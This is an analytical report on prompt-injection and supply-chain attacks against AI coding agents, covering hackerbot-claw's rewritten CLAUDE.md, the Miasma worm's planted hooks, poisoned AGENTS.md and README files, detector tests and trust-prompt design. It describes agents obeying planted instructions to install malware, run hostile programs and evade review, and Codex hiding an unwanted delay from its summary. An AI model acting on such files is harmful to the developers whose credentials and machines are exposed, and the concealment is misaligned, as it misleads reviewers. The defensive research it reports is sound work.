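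### A pull request that rewrote CLAUDE.md

On 28 February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw sent a pull request to ambient-code/platform, an open-source project that used Claude Code to review incoming changes. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the pull request replaced 109 lines of documentation in the project's CLAUDE.md with friendly, casually worded instructions for Claude to add a notice to the README, commit and push that edit, and post a comment approving the pull request.

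The review ran as a GitHub Actions workflow, a set of steps that GitHub runs on its servers when something happens in a repository. It downloaded the outsider's version of the project and told Claude to read CLAUDE.md as its main instructions, so the attacker's text reached the model before any maintainer had accepted it. Li and colleagues had used the same weakness in their test of Codex with an override file. The workflow's settings also let any GitHub user start it, which Anthropic calls a significant security risk in its documentation.

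Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, refused the attacker's instructions. It identified the attack within 82 seconds and posted a warning, according to *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for Pillar Security (Cohen, 2026). Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with instructions that looked like an ordinary review policy, and Claude refused those too.

A record of the second review shows that Claude recognised the attack after reading the list of changes in the pull request and noticing that the CLAUDE.md in its context was the new version from that pull request. Models don't usually have this information. If a maintainer had merged the file and a developer had then cloned the project, her agent would have received the same text with no sign that an outsider had just written it. The refusals are therefore better evidence about reviews of pull requests than about everyday sessions. Even in a review,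 this information may not be enough, since Codex approved the change in Li and colleagues' test although the override file was part of it.

As a second safeguard, the workflow limited Claude to a few commands for reading pull requests and commenting on them. Sharma argues that this would have protected the project even if Claude had been fooled. The limits would have blocked the README edit and the commit, but Claude could still have posted the fake approval as a comment, and a hurried maintainer might have believed it.

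### What the same attacker did without persuading a model

hackerbot-claw did much more damage at other projects, where workflows simply ran code from its pull requests. The two analyses disagree on how many. Sharma lists seven targets and says in one place that at least four ran the attacker's code and in another that at least six did. Cohen lists six targets and considers this confirmed for three. Part of the disagreement concerns projects at Microsoft and Datadog, where Sharma takes unexplained pauses of about two and a half minutes in the logs as signs that the code ran.

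The worst case was the attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. Its workflow included a comment that code from pull requests was "never executed", but one step ran a file from the pull request. The attacker used a stolen access token to make the repository private, delete 97 releases and publish a malicious version of Trivy's VS Code extension.

Whenever a developer opened a workspace, that extension tried to start five coding agents in the background with their approval checks turned off. It told them to collect the developer's passwords and keys and send them away, and one version described this as a legally required investigation. The extension passed its text to the agents directly, as if the user had typed it, so ranking user messages above files would not have helped. A later version told the agents to upload what they found to a repository with a specific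 name under the developer's own account. Cohen found no public repository with that name, so there may have been no victims, or the data may have been sent another way.

The account described itself as an autonomous AI agent, but Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and made the main decisions, and used a language model to do the work quickly.

Claude's refusals contrast with another attack that month. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that somebody put instructions in the title of an issue in the repository of Cline, the open-source coding agent. Cline used Claude to sort new issues. The attackers stole the token for publishing Cline's npm package and released an unauthorised version, which installed the agent OpenClaw on roughly 4,000 developers' systems in eight hours. An issue title is not a project file, but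 the attack shows that following instructions in a stranger's text has already caused harm on a large scale.

### Settings planted through stolen accounts

On 3 June 2026, a worm called Miasma began adding agent and editor settings to other people's repositories. A worm is malicious software that spreads itself, in this case by stealing developers' access tokens and using them to change whatever projects those tokens can reach. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* examines a commit to mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on websites. The commit's title said that it updated dependencies. In fact it added a 4.3 MB malicious program and five ways of starting it:

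- a hook in Claude Code's settings, which runs at the start of a session
- the same hook in Gemini CLI's settings
- a VS Code task, which runs when the folder opens
- a replacement for the command that runs the project's tests
- a Cursor rule, which asks the agent to run the program as part of project setup

Only the Cursor rule needs a model to follow it. Its author described the step as required, and Kao and colleagues had found that agents were more likely to carry out a step that looked required than one that looked optional. SafeDep doesn't report whether any Cursor agent complied.

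Opening the folder in VS Code or starting Claude Code there can run the program. SafeDep warns that this happens "with no further interaction", which is too strong for a fresh clone, because both products normally show a trust prompt first. But a regular contributor who had trusted her copy months earlier and then downloaded the worm's changes would probably see no new prompt, because her trust still applies to the folder after its contents change.

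The attacker pushed the commit straight to the project's main branch, so nobody reviewed it. The commit listed its author as "github-actions", a name that GitHub's own automation uses but that anyone can enter. In a Microsoft repository, Azure/durabletask, the attacker used a real contributor's token and backdated the commit to 2020. Anyone who checked the commit history would have been misled about who added these files and when.

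The worm changed five repositories belonging to mantine-datatable's maintainer within 49 seconds. His account was suspended at the time, so his wife posted the warning. A search of GitHub found 123 repositories, across dozens of accounts, with the planted Claude Code and Gemini CLI settings. SafeDep regards this as a minimum because the search covers only each project's default branch.

The figure doesn't measure how many computers ran the program. The attackers had clearly stolen many tokens, and one account they used to publish stolen data had more than 200 repositories. But another branch of the worm was spreading through 57 malicious npm packages at the same time, and some or all of the tokens could have come from there. SafeDep did not establish how the attackers first got access. Attackers planted these settings widely, and the settings could run commands, but how often they did so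 is uncertain.

Attackers still commonly gain access through stolen accounts. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) reports that two later campaigns, Gheist and Testmetest, also relied on stolen developer credentials. It lists the configuration of AI coding assistants among the blind spots that the campaigns exposed.

### Malicious projects that agents find for themselves

In the FakeGit campaign, agents recommended malicious projects to developers based on the projects' READMEs. Attackers who create their own projects don't need to steal an account or get a pull request accepted.

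Unlike the planted instructions in most experiments, this kind of influence doesn't tell the agent to do anything. A README can mislead an agent just by describing a malicious project as useful and well maintained. OpenAI's rule that models should treat text in tool results as information doesn't protect against this, because the information is false. An agent comparing libraries has good reason to read their READMEs, but each README's author has an interest in which library it picks. Someone still has to install the project before it can do harm. A developer may check a recommendation less carefully when it comes from an agent that seems to have compared the alternatives, and if she has asked the agent to install whatever it picks, she may not check at all.

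In the last week of October 2026, the security company JFrog reported 42 repositories seeded with hostile AGENTS.md files. Alfred and Bob (2026) mention the report in *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files*, which describes a scanner they built to protect Bob, an agent that runs unattended with real credentials. They say the campaign used about 13 MB of padding, but they don't say whether any agent obeyed the instructions.

 

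Alfred and Bob call the oversized files decoys but don't otherwise explain the padding. It may have kept the files out of search results, since SafeDep notes that GitHub's code search skips files larger than about 384 KB. It is also unclear whether the attackers created the 42 repositories or broke into them. The figure counts repositories where an agent could have encountered the instructions, not agents that followed them.

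### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

In the clearest published case of an agent acting on a hostile instruction file outside a test, the file was in a customer's Downloads folder, not a repository. Forever Security, which monitors AI agents on its customers' computers, stopped the agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package, before any code ran. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, traces the instruction to the file, an AGENTS.md. Nobody knew how it had got there.

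The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the malicious instructions near the end. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that the file's length and dull tone helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. The file asked Codex to add a tool server to its own settings, and the command to start that server installed the package. Codex had to follow the instructions only once. The settings apply to the whole computer, so Codex would have run the command again in later sessions, in any project.

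It is less clear what the package would have done. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), function-color belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows systems, but the planted file started the installation with a program found only on macOS.

Forever then tested the attack in its own laboratory. Most attempts replaced the malware with a harmless program that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package only once. Codex ran the code in more than 90% of attempts. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, with an instruction to send the agent's requests through what looked like a company's internal gateway. Following it would have given an attacker the user's login token. Claude complied about half the time.

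These rates don't show that Codex is almost twice as obedient as Claude Code, because an attacker wrote the first file specifically for Codex, the researchers wrote the second, and the two files asked for different things. Forever does report that Claude was much harder to fool. But the 50% rate is for an attack that the researchers had already found to work, so a less carefully written file would probably succeed less often.

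Forever's explanation for how the file arrived is plausible. A web page can start a download and choose the file's name and contents, and Forever built a page that did this. David reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried it, Chrome, Edge and Firefox showed a notification but saved the file without asking, while Brave asked first. However, nobody has shown that the attacker used this method.

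Someone must also start an agent in that folder, and Codex follows an AGENTS.md there only if the user has trusted the folder. Forever says that about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads. Its customers are companies, so a large company could count toward that half because of a single employee. But Claude Code would also read a CLAUDE.md in Downloads when working in any project unpacked there.

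### Demonstrations that were not attacks

Researchers have shown that a README can make an agent run a hostile program, but none of the attacks above worked that way. On 25 June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated a repository with no obviously malicious code. The repository's routine setup steps could lead Claude Code to fetch a program from elsewhere and give an outsider control of the machine, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*.

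In July, The Hacker News (2026) described a demonstration in which a README recommended running a security checker before opening a pull request. When the researchers asked an agent to test the project's security, it ran the supposed checker, which started a hostile program without a warning or an approval prompt. The Hacker News contrasts this with attacks through settings files, which trigger Claude Code's trust prompt.

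That is a real advantage for an attacker, so the lack of reported cases is slightly surprising. It may partly reflect what people have looked for. Nakibly and Babo's search of popular READMEs covered only hidden text, so it would have missed the line about the security checker, which was in plain sight and looked like normal advice.

### Which attacks depended on the model

| Case | How it arrived | What had to act on it | Known result |
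|---|---|---|---|
| hackerbot-claw's CLAUDE.md | pull request | the model | Claude refused twice |
| Miasma's hooks, tasks and test commands | stolen account | the harness, editor or package manager | planted widely; number of computers affected unknown |
| Miasma's Cursor rule | stolen account | the model | unknown |
| FakeGit's READMEs | lookalike project | the model, then whoever installed the project | agents recommended the projects |
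| JFrog's 42 repositories | unclear | the model | unknown |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | outside any repository, method unknown | the model, then Codex's settings | the agent tried to install malware, and Forever stopped it |

hackerbot-claw offers the nearest thing to a direct comparison, because one attacker tried both approaches within two days. Ordinary software ran its code at three projects or more, while both attempts to persuade a model failed. Miasma's authors seem to have reached a similar view of which method is more dependable, since four of their five triggers bypassed the model. The Cursor rule cost them a few more lines of text and might have caught somebody whom the others missed.

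A stolen account is the most powerful route because it lets an attacker avoid review and reach people who already use the project and may have trusted their copy of it. A pull request needs no stolen password, but it leaves a public record and at first affects only systems that process unreviewed contributions. An attacker who creates a lookalike project controls every file from the start but has to get someone to choose it.

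A file dropped outside a repository has no maintainer, reviewer or change history, which makes it harder to investigate afterwards, as Forever found. But it only takes effect if an agent happens to start in a directory where it will load the file.

### Victims nobody has counted

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that Forever's report is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures. Sharma's article promotes his company's product between descriptions of the attacks.

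This matters more for some claims than for others. hackerbot-claw's pull requests and Miasma's commits were public, so other people could examine them. Two companies analysed hackerbot-claw separately, and Datadog, one of its targets, also published an account of the campaign. Forever's case happened on an unnamed customer's private computer, so readers have to rely on the company for almost everything except the agents' behaviour, which others can test.

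Failed attacks rarely become public. Claude's refusals are known because the review took place in a public repository and GitHub kept a record of it. If an agent ignores a planted instruction on someone's laptop, or obeys it and the theft leaves no obvious trace, the owner may never learn that the instruction was there. Without counts of these unnoticed failures and successes, nobody can calculate how often real attacks succeed, and success rates from experiments are no substitute.

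## Why have developers' threat models not kept up?

A threat model is a statement of what a team wants to protect, from whom, and which inputs an attacker might control. In 2020, the date library's maintainers could sensibly have listed the code, build scripts and dependencies as dangerous inputs, because computers run them, and left out README.md and CONTRIBUTING.md, because only people read them. That threat model is now wrong, even if nobody has edited either file since, because contributors have started using agents that read them too.

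Nothing in the repository records this change. A team has an obvious occasion to ask what could go wrong when it adds a login page, but a developer who installs an agent is changing only her own tools, and the maintainers probably never hear about it.

### Three assumptions that used to work

The old threat model treats documentation as harmless. That was never quite true, since a README's author could always persuade someone to run a harmful command, but a person still had to read the command and decide to run it.

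When an agent opens a file, the text enters its context and can prompt the next command. Yet developers also still seem to assume that reading is safe and only running things is dangerous. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully.

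The question asked them to compare types of access, so this doesn't prove that they think reading carries no risk. Many do see one danger in it, since 61.7% would never let an agent access sensitive data. But that danger is a leak, which is a different risk from the agent following instructions planted in a file. Someone who approves a request to open the README is deciding whether the agent may see the file, and the harm would come from what the agent does after reading it.

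Finally, maintainers assume that they can review a change before it affects anyone. hackerbot-claw's CLAUDE.md reached Claude before any maintainer had accepted it, because Claude was the reviewer. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem. In several cases, an agent reviewing changes to an instruction file loaded the file as its own instructions and obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess.

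### What reviewers notice

Even when people review a file first, they may not recognise a planted instruction. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people three READMEs each from their collection and asked them to mark sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. They didn't mention security, because they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary reading. Nobody identified the planted instruction as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 questionnaires, the participant reported nothing unusual. In 18, they criticised only grammar or phrasing, and in 3 they vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate.

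The group was small and unrepresentative. Even if one in ten such readers would normally spot the instruction, there would be about a one-in-five chance that nobody in a group of 15 would. The participants were aged 23 to 30 and came from one European university, and most were graduate students, not maintainers. A maintainer reviewing a pull request also sees the new lines highlighted, while these readers had to find one bad sentence in a whole file.

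Readers are probably much more likely to notice a planted instruction if they are looking for one. When Kao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether READMEs were safe, it flagged 90% of those with a planted instruction and none of the clean ones. It flagged only 30% when the instruction was in a linked document. So the instructions could be spotted, but people who read a README to use or improve it have no particular reason to look for them.

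In a larger study of real reviews, Yang and colleagues collected 2,870 pull requests that added or changed instruction files in 2,246 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. Reviewers commented on the instruction file in only 1,200 of these and raised a concern about it in only 792 (27.6%). In another 949, they commented on the pull request but not on that file. Part of the reason is that 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, most often code, which reviewers had to attend to as well. Fewer than 2% of the comments on instruction files mentioned security.

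A reviewer who leaves no comment may have read the file and found nothing wrong, so these figures could make reviewers look more careless than they are. But the sample excludes changes that maintainers push directly and pull requests with no comments from anyone other than the author. Both exclusions make review look more common than it is. Code doesn't always get much discussion either. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 65% of pull requests drew no comments.

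Handing the review to an AI agent doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues had Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code review 446 of the pull requests, and each agent found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. Of 38 concerns about security, OpenCode and Claude Code each found one, and Codex found none. Agents got no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers hadn't raised, and the study didn't test deliberately hidden attacks. Still, a maintainer shouldn't take an agent's approval of an instruction file as evidence that a careful person would approve it.

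Once a bad file is in the project, a developer may not find out that it has influenced her code. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* reports that in the experiment with malicious CLAUDE.md files, Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode mentioned it almost exclusively in its reasoning trace, which a developer can easily skip.

### Knowing about the risk is not enough

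Many developers know that coding agents pose security risks but still approve their actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Most were very or extremely concerned about excessive permissions (64%) and unsafe commands (62%). Yet 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review.

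Those who knew of an incident or worrying practice did this more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The two groups probably differ in some way the survey didn't capture, since learning about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. The group that knew of none also had only 46 people. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that more warnings would solve the problem.

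Being careful with code doesn't seem to make developers more careful about an agent's actions either. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits a threat model in which the danger is bad code. Code review can catch a flaw that the agent adds to the date library, but it may miss the agent reading a private file and sending it away, because those actions can leave no trace in the code.

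Fatigue is a simpler explanation for at least some of these habits. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues cite a figure showing that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

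Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample is representative. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mainly because many people had finished suspiciously fast. Approving an action without close review can be sensible on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it. But a threat model that relies on a person to check every action is probably unrealistic.

### Who the vendors hold responsible

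In 2025, Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI all declined to treat hostile instruction files as flaws in their products. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack in which Pillar Security hid instructions in a rules file with invisible characters. Pillar reported it to Cursor on 26 February. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to that position on 8 March, after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub answered on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

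GitHub's advice to be careful has some merit, because users can see the code that Copilot suggests. But they couldn't see the instruction behind it, and neither could a maintainer who reviewed the rules file on GitHub, because pull request pages didn't reveal the hidden characters. On 1 May, GitHub started showing a warning on files that contain hidden text, which gave users information they needed to be careful.

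NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious package that wrote an AGENTS.md file when it detected that it was running in Codex's environment. Codex then added an unwanted five-minute delay to the developer's program and didn't mention it in the pull request's summary. After NVIDIA reported the attack on 1 July 2025, OpenAI asked what it added beyond the risk of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a developer would see the change in the diff (the line-by-line list of edits). On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment" but sees the redirected agent as a new dimension of an existing risk.

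Vendors have been more willing to fix flaws in how their software handles settings. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their agents after researchers showed that a project's settings could run commands before the user had agreed to it. Vendors seem to treat a problem as a bug if the product skipped its own safeguard, but if the user let the agent read a file and the model followed it, they tend to regard that as the user's decision. There are exceptions, since some vendors changed their harnesses after Li and colleagues' reports on context privilege escalation.

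This rule is workable for vendors because a programmer can add a missing prompt but can't write a fix that makes a model always judge text correctly. However, it leaves users to recognise the sentences that Kao and colleagues' readers missed. Users also don't choose which files the harness loads by default or what role it gives those files.

### "They could already edit the code"

OpenAI's reply is a version of the common argument that hostile instructions in a project's AGENTS.md give an attacker no new abilities, because anyone who can change that file can also change the project's code. For example, if a developer is about to run the date library's tests, an attacker with full access to the project can put malicious code in the tests without needing to influence a model.

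Protecting the instruction file while leaving the build scripts open would achieve little against some attackers. The package in NVIDIA's demonstration was already running code when it wrote the AGENTS.md file, and the attackers behind Miasma had stolen accounts that let them change any file.

The argument is weaker for an outsider who needs a maintainer's approval. A sentence that recommends a setup script may get through review more easily than the same command in a build file. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they didn't compare the same change in both places, and apparently nobody else has either. Some files also don't get the same checks as code. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), who worked with the toll-road company Transurban, report in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* that companies trust skill files as much as source code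 but rarely scan their dependencies, review them or check their origin.

An outsider may not need approval if an agent loads instructions from an unmerged pull request. A defender of the argument could reply that running unreviewed code on a server is just as bad, and hackerbot-claw found several projects that did this. But people who would never run a stranger's code may see no harm in asking an agent to read it. Whoever put the hostile AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder also didn't need access to any project's code.

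The most damaging objection is that the argument assumes the victim will run the code. Developers often look through an unfamiliar project to decide whether to run it. Malicious code does nothing while they view it in a tool that only displays it, but an agent with permission to run commands could run it during the review.

### When the inspector is the target

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed this in 2026 with the demonstration in which a README recommended a hostile "security checker". The researchers added the checker and some supporting files to a copy of geopy, a Python library that looks up the coordinates of addresses, and asked agents to perform security testing on the result. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents were in modes where an AI classifier decides which commands need a person's approval.

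Both agents examined the checker, judged it safe and ran it. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but ran it anyway. The request for a security review helped the attacker, because running a security checker looked like part of the job.

AI Now designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the project contained any prompt injection, and neither model found the attack. More obvious attempts can fail. According to AI Now, Claude Code detected an instruction to delete code that the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, had planted for agents, but some other agents did not.

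AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate. It also didn't try to break out of a sandbox, so a developer who inspected the project on an isolated machine without passwords or keys might have lost very little. The institute concludes that the weakness can't be fixed at the model level and warns against rapidly adopting AI agents for cyber defence. One demonstration on four models can't support such a broad conclusion, but it does show that a developer can't treat an agent's inspection as a harmless step before deciding whether to trust a project.

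AI Now contacted both companies, although their policies for reporting security flaws did not cover the attack. Those policies also reflect a threat model that did not include this attack.

### How long earlier remedies took

Several older features gave ordinary-looking files the power to run commands, and their makers took years to settle on a safer default.

| Feature | What gained power | Main remedy | Time taken |
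|---|---|---|---|
| Modelines in the text editor Vim | a line of editor settings inside a text file, which could run commands when someone opened the file | Vim disabled expressions in modelines by default in 2019 | 17 years from an early published flaw (2002) |
| Windows AutoRun | a small file on a disc or USB stick that named a program to start | Microsoft disabled it for USB sticks in Windows 7 (2009), then in older versions through an update (2011) | 16 years from Windows 95 |
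| Microsoft Office macros | small programs inside documents | Office began blocking macros in files from the internet by default in 2022 | 27 years from the first widespread Word macro virus (1995) |
| Visual Studio Code tasks and settings | files in a project folder that could run commands | Workspace Trust, which restricts a folder until the user trusts it (2021) | 6 years from the editor's first release (2015) |

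The delays have different starting points, so they don't show which company was slowest. AutoRun is the closest parallel to a project's README, because the file format stayed the same while the media carrying it changed. In 1995, software publishers made most of the discs that people put into their computers. Later, people carried USB sticks between computers, and any infected computer could write to them. The Conficker worm exploited this from 2008.

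Microsoft Office's macro warnings show the weakness of relying mainly on users to decide what is safe. Word 97 warned people about macros, but attackers learned to write documents that told readers to enable them. In 2022, Microsoft removed that easy choice for files that Windows had marked as coming from the internet. It briefly reversed the change that July after feedback from users, some of whom had work that depended on macros.

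All of these companies and projects could keep the feature. Most people who open a Word document don't need its macros, and most text files work fine without expressions in a modeline. A similar default for agents would disrupt more ordinary work, since a developer who asks an agent to install a stranger's project usually needs it to follow the stranger's README. VS Code's restricted mode, which disables agents, has the same drawback.

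### What the security catalogues cover

Teams often build a threat model from a published list of attacks. The nonprofit OWASP publishes widely used lists of software risks, and the research nonprofit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

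ATLAS now has names for much of what this kind of attacker does. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to an agent's system prompt, knowledge sources or tool settings that outlast a single agent and affect others sharing its configuration. This description fits a planted hook well and a rewritten CLAUDE.md fairly well. A planted README is closer to MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers malicious content left where an agent's tools will retrieve it. ATLAS also includes Pillar's hidden-text attack as a case study, according to PromptRiskDB's *Rules File Backdoor*. In February, MITRE (2026) listed prompt injection and changes to an agent's configuration among the common techniques in its investigations of OpenClaw.

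The match is worse for a maintainer who starts from her own files. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* names `.claude/settings.json` and `.vscode/tasks.json`, but as files an attacker might obtain to find passwords or learn what an agent can do. She could conclude from that entry that she should keep these files secret, when the greater danger in a public project is that somebody changes them. None of the three ATLAS entries mentions READMEs or AGENTS.md by name.

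MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects they involve, such as files or processes. It has not yet defined those objects for these three techniques, so a team can look up the attacks in D3FEND but can't find countermeasures for them there.

OWASP also covers these risks, but more broadly. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP connects prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. An SC Media article produced with OWASP's generative AI project uses Pillar's attack as an example of supply-chain risk. Yang, Fu and colleagues report that OWASP has a separate entry for malicious skills, AST01, which it rates as critical.

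The date library's maintainers could therefore take attack names from these catalogues when they update their 2020 threat model. They would still have to work out which of their files an agent might read, and add README.md to the list of inputs an attacker may control.

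## Can the agent's software limit what a file may order?

The agent's software can partly limit what a file may order. A harness can block an agent's access to certain files or the internet, and those limits apply whatever the model has read. Software is much worse at recognising a hostile instruction or making sure that a model ignores one.

### Detecting planted instructions

A detector examines a file before the agent acts on it and marks it as safe or unsafe. Kao and colleagues tested 18 detectors on clean READMEs, READMEs with a planted instruction, and READMEs that linked to such an instruction. Twelve of the detectors were scanners from LLM Guard, a toolkit that looks for content such as code, personal data or banned words. The other six were general-purpose language models, which were asked only whether each README was safe.

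| Detector | Flagged clean files | Flagged planted instruction | Flagged instruction behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize (scanner) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode (scanner) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings (scanner) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection (scanner) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
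| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The other eight scanners caught nothing, but several of them checked for unrelated things, such as violent topics or the names of competing companies. BanSubstrings caught everything, but its default list of suspicious words includes "test" and "hello", so it also flagged most of the clean files.

The language models did better, and newer ones with a more careful prompt would probably do better still. But the rates are all multiples of 10%, so the samples may have been as small as ten files. A detector that wrongly flags one clean file in ten would flag none in a sample of ten clean files about a third of the time.

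Small false alarm rates matter because hostile files are rare. Suppose that one README in 10,000 is hostile (*p*), and that a detector catches 90% of hostile files (*d*) and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones (*f*). The chance that an alarm is real is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.9%

In a million READMEs, the detector would catch 90 of the 100 hostile files and raise 9,999 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, it could flag only about one clean file in 11,000. Hostile READMEs may be even rarer than 100 in a million. At the rate Nakibly and Babo found for hidden attacks, four in two million, about one alarm in 5,600 would be real.

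A false alarm does less harm if the agent can keep working. In Claude Code's auto mode, a detector checks files and other tool results, and the harness adds a warning to the context if something looks like an attack. The model then decides how to respond, so the warning makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Training on message roles

Training a model to favour higher-ranked messages helps when a file openly contradicts the user, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep track of which text came from whom.

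The harness marks the start of each message with special tokens that ordinary text can't contain, so a model could identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last genuine marker. But in normal training conversations, the style of a message matches its source. A model that guesses the role from style gets the same answers as one that checks the marker, so training does little to favor the more reliable method.

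Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that current models from several companies can treat text in a tool result as the user's if it imitates a user message. Retraining an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist one kind of imitation gave it little or no resistance to another.

Edelman and colleagues propose comparing the role the model assigns to each piece of text with its true role, which the software running the model always has on record. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, estimates the assigned role from the model's internal activity. If the model treats part of a tool result as the user's words, the two roles don't match and the software raises an alarm. The researchers trained their probes on conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks in them. At false alarm rates below 1%, these probes still caught more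 attacks than probes trained on examples of attacks. They also add very little computation.

The probes detect only impersonation, though. A planted setup step in a README can work even when the model correctly classifies it as documentation. A hostile AGENTS.md that the harness has put in a user message causes no mismatch either. Users of a commercial model can't add a probe themselves, because only whoever runs the model can see its internal activity.

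### One yes for a whole folder

A trust prompt appears before the developer has had much chance to look at the folder's contents. If she approves the date library, she accepts its hooks, tool servers and other settings together, including any she hasn't read.

The trust prompts often give the user little information about a project's tool servers. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compares four command-line agents as of May 2026. Gemini CLI listed the project's tool servers by name, Cursor gave a general warning about such servers, and Claude Code and Copilot CLI did not mention them. Older versions of Claude Code gave a warning and let the user trust the folder without its tool servers, but version 2.1 removed both the warning and the option. The default answer in all four agents was "yes".

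A developer who checks the obvious settings can still miss one that runs code. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes how a trusted project's environment settings could make Claude Code run a program from the repository in place of Git, without any hook or tool server.

A developer's decision to trust a project folder also covers files that arrive later, as Miasma's settings did, because many agents store the folder's location, not its contents. A new tool-server definition may come from someone who joined the project after she trusted the folder. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In February 2026, all three vendors declined to treat it as a flaw. Anthropic expects teams to catch bad changes in code review, and OpenAI was concerned that more prompts would cause approval fatigue.

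Mindgard proposes that a user's approval of a file that can run commands should cover only the contents they approved. The harness would store a fingerprint of each file at approval and check the file against it at the start of every session. If the file had changed, the harness would show the difference and who committed it, then request approval again. Since these files rarely change, most developers would seldom see the request. VS Code already requests approval again when a tool server's configuration changes. Codex does something similar for hooks, but according to Datadog Security Labs it fingerprints only the hook's definition. Both the script that the hook calls and the project's tool-server settings can change without a new review.

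Fingerprints work better for settings than for prose, because most projects keep editing their instruction files, and people asked to approve every corrected typo would soon click yes out of habit. A simpler option for unfamiliar projects is to limit how long approval lasts. GitHub lets Copilot CLI users trust a folder for the current session only.

### Loading instructions from the reviewed branch

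hackerbot-claw's CLAUDE.md reached Claude because the review workflow started the agent inside the proposed version of the project. A pull request involves two branches, or lines of changes: the base branch, which the maintainers have accepted, and the head branch, which contains the proposal. A safer workflow takes the agent's instructions from the base branch:

1. The workflow copies the base branch to the server and starts the agent there, so the harness loads only instructions and settings that are already part of the project.
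2. It gives the agent the proposed change as a list of edited lines, or puts the proposed files in a separate subfolder.
3. The agent examines any change to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md as material under review.
4. If the maintainers accept the change, the new instructions apply from the next review onwards.

GitHub can similarly take the workflow itself from the project's default branch. It warns that this doesn't help if a later step runs code from the proposal. With an agent, loading the proposal's instruction files can be enough to cause trouble, even if no step runs the proposal's code.

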